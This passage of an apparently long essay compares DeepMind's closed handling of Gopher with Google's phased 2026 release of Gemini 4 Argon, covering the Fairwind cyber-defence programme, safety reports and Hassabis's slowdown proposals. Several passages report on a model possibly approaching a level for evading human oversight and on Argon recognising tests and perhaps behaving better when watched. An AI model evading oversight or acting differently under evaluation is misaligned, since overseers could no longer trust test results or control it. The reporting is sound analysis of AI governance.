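Outside researchers also benefited. Stanford's HELM comparison had used about 400 million tokens per model. At Argon's introductory prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a test of that size would cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on how much the model wrote. Smaller checks cost far less, and Willison paid about 20 cents to have Carbon, another Gemini 4 model, draw a pelican on a bicycle.

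In February 2025, Hassabis still described Google as an open research company. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that it had "published almost all of our innovations", including the transformer and AlphaGo. In April, the Financial Times reported on delays to DeepMind's publications.

By January 2026 Hassabis had told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant companies across the industry could no longer share some research so openly, "which is a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". DeepMind's ethics board had a different concern in 2022, when it worried that the Chinchilla paper might help careless companies.

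Hassabis believed that the loss of open research was helping to slow AI down, though he did not estimate by how much. He said this "may be a good thing" because society had a lot to think through. People at other leading laboratories generally told Albergotti that secrecy made no difference, since staff changed employers so often that their companies might as well publish. Chinchilla gives some support to both views, because other companies learned from its paper and also hired, or were founded by, former DeepMind staff.

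Google also faced criticism in 2025 for publishing the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. *Gemini 2.5*, which introduced the model that March, gave scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. DeepMind had written up its tests of Gopher before announcing the model. A long delay is harder to accept once the public can use a model, because people are then exposed to risks they cannot yet read about.

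Google later published more about safety. For Argon it produced a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control, and has sections on testing by outside organisations. Rae and colleagues had mostly measured abusive language, bias and factual mistakes in Gopher.

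Google was much vaguer about how it had made the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the two documents, summarised their account of its training as the usual data sources and typical methods. He also wanted more detail on the safeguards, but thought Google was protecting trade secrets. A competitor could probably learn much more about building a language model from the Gopher paper than from the documents on Argon.

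Google released its smaller Gemma models more openly than Gemini, letting anyone download them. By August 2026 people had done so more than 900 million times. Google's *Gemma 4* reported that a version with 31 billion parameters ranked third among open models on a public leaderboard. Google was now giving models away as well as selling access to them, whereas in 2021 DeepMind had refused to share any of its language models, even those far smaller than Gemma 4.

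### Hassabis supports a slowdown

While Google competed in AI, Hassabis continued to warn about competition, telling Axios in February 2025 that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. In July 2026, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he proposed that the United States set up a standards body and that developers share each new model with it 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the leading laboratories could agree to slow down together.

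A shared delay would address a problem that DeepMind had faced with Sparrow. A company that delays a release alone may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and the public is no safer if the rival's product has the same faults. Delaying together removes much of that disadvantage, but only if all the important developers take part.

The following month Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind. He and Pichai told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory, including the development of Gemini. Pichai told staff that they had to "continue to move fast".

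On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for the industry to slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems so that they could check its safety measures and report incidents. According to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*, Hassabis replied that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work. He linked it to his own proposal for a standards body.

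This was consistent with what he had said since 2022, but he no longer decided when Google released a model. His statement also supported a direction for the whole industry without committing Google to a delay of its own. Google announced Argon 18 days later.

### Thirteen days of restricted access

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google said the model could find serious flaws in software, confirm them and repair them without human help. Those skills could also help attackers, who need to find the same flaws.

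Google first gave Argon to a group of organisations in its Fairwind Program, which it had started four weeks earlier. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) listed the programme's priorities as governments, operators of essential services such as hospitals and power networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. More than 650 partners had joined by then. They had to restrict use to their own security staff and protect accounts with more than a password. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* added that they could not share or resell access.

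These organisations received a version without cyber guardrails, which make a model refuse certain requests about hacking. Google relied instead on choosing who could use it. Hassabis had told Perrigo in 2025 that giving a technology to people who would use it well while keeping it from criminals and hostile states was "a really hard conundrum to solve". Fairwind is an attempt to do both for one kind of work.

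Google gave safety as the reason for keeping everyone else waiting. It said that it could release a model this capable safely only in phases, and that it was still adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers, as reported in Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* listed four areas in which the company wanted stronger protection:

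- misuse by people
- prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads
- monitoring for signs that the model is pursuing aims its developers did not intend
- the isolated computer environments in which it works

Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release. The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon* suggested that Google wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington like Anthropic's over its Mythos models. That could have been another motive, but the newspaper quoted no one at Google saying so.

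On 13 October Google opened Argon to paying developers and businesses worldwide, and to subscribers of its two most expensive consumer plans. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that people with free accounts still could not use it. Google reserved the version without cyber guardrails for vetted defenders and said it would admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind.

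Google explained in the safety report why it thought some restriction was necessary. Its safety framework sets levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching such levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also could not rule out that the model was approaching a separate level for evading human oversight. Google released Argon because it considered the safeguards adequate, but it had not shown that the underlying model was harmless.

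Google also had commercial reasons to hurry. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* described the launch as an effort to regain ground after months of delays and the departures of several Gemini leaders. Google had abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro in September, after Pichai had originally promised it for June. The published dates cannot show whether Google opened Argon as soon as its safeguards were ready or finished the safeguards in time for a launch it needed.

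### How the restriction compares with Gopher's

| | Gopher, from December 2021 | Gemini 4 Argon, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who got access | DeepMind's researchers, and later the organisers of one contest through DeepMind | Google staff and selected cyber defenders at first, then paying customers |
| How long the restriction lasted | No end date | 13 days for most paying customers; no end date for the version without cyber guardrails |
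| Stated test for wider access | None | Stronger safeguards in four areas, with checks under Google's safety framework |

Google chose Argon's first users because they could use it for defence. Flynn wrote that early access gave them time to strengthen their systems before attackers could exploit the same abilities. Thirteen days is very little time for a hospital or power company to repair its software, because even if a model can write a fix in minutes, people still have to test and install it. But criminals did not get the unrestricted version on 13 October, so defenders kept part of their advantage. Nobody outside DeepMind got a comparable benefit from its refusal to share Gopher.

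Google also had a different reason for caution. DeepMind had cited Sparrow's flaws, while Google was mainly worried about what Argon could do well. Better accuracy would have made Sparrow easier to release, but Argon becomes more dangerous if misused as it gets better at finding software flaws. Google therefore needed safeguards that depended on the user, and could not just wait for a better model.

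Argon's restriction was also much shorter than Gopher's if the time before each model's announcement is included. Mowshowitz reports that Argon's knowledge ends in March 2026, so Google probably finished training it less than seven months before the public heard of it. Gopher had existed for a year when DeepMind announced it, and the announcement gave no timetable for release.

The greatest improvement is that Google named conditions at all. Gopher had none, so outsiders could not judge whether restricting it had served its purpose. For Argon, they know which safeguards Google wanted to strengthen, and they can attack the public version to test them.

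But Google set the conditions and decided when it had met them. Google wrote in the model card that the results of simulated attacks "satisfied required launch thresholds". Mowshowitz complained that he often could not tell what the scores in the safety report meant. He also noted that Argon was much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise that it was being tested. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, although he found evidence both for and against a large effect.

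The standards body Hassabis proposed would have moved some of this judgement outside the company and allowed 30 days for it. The US government may have received Argon before the announcement, so its testers could have had longer than the 13 days counted from that date. However, Google involved them voluntarily and made the final decision itself, as DeepMind's executives had done with Gopher.
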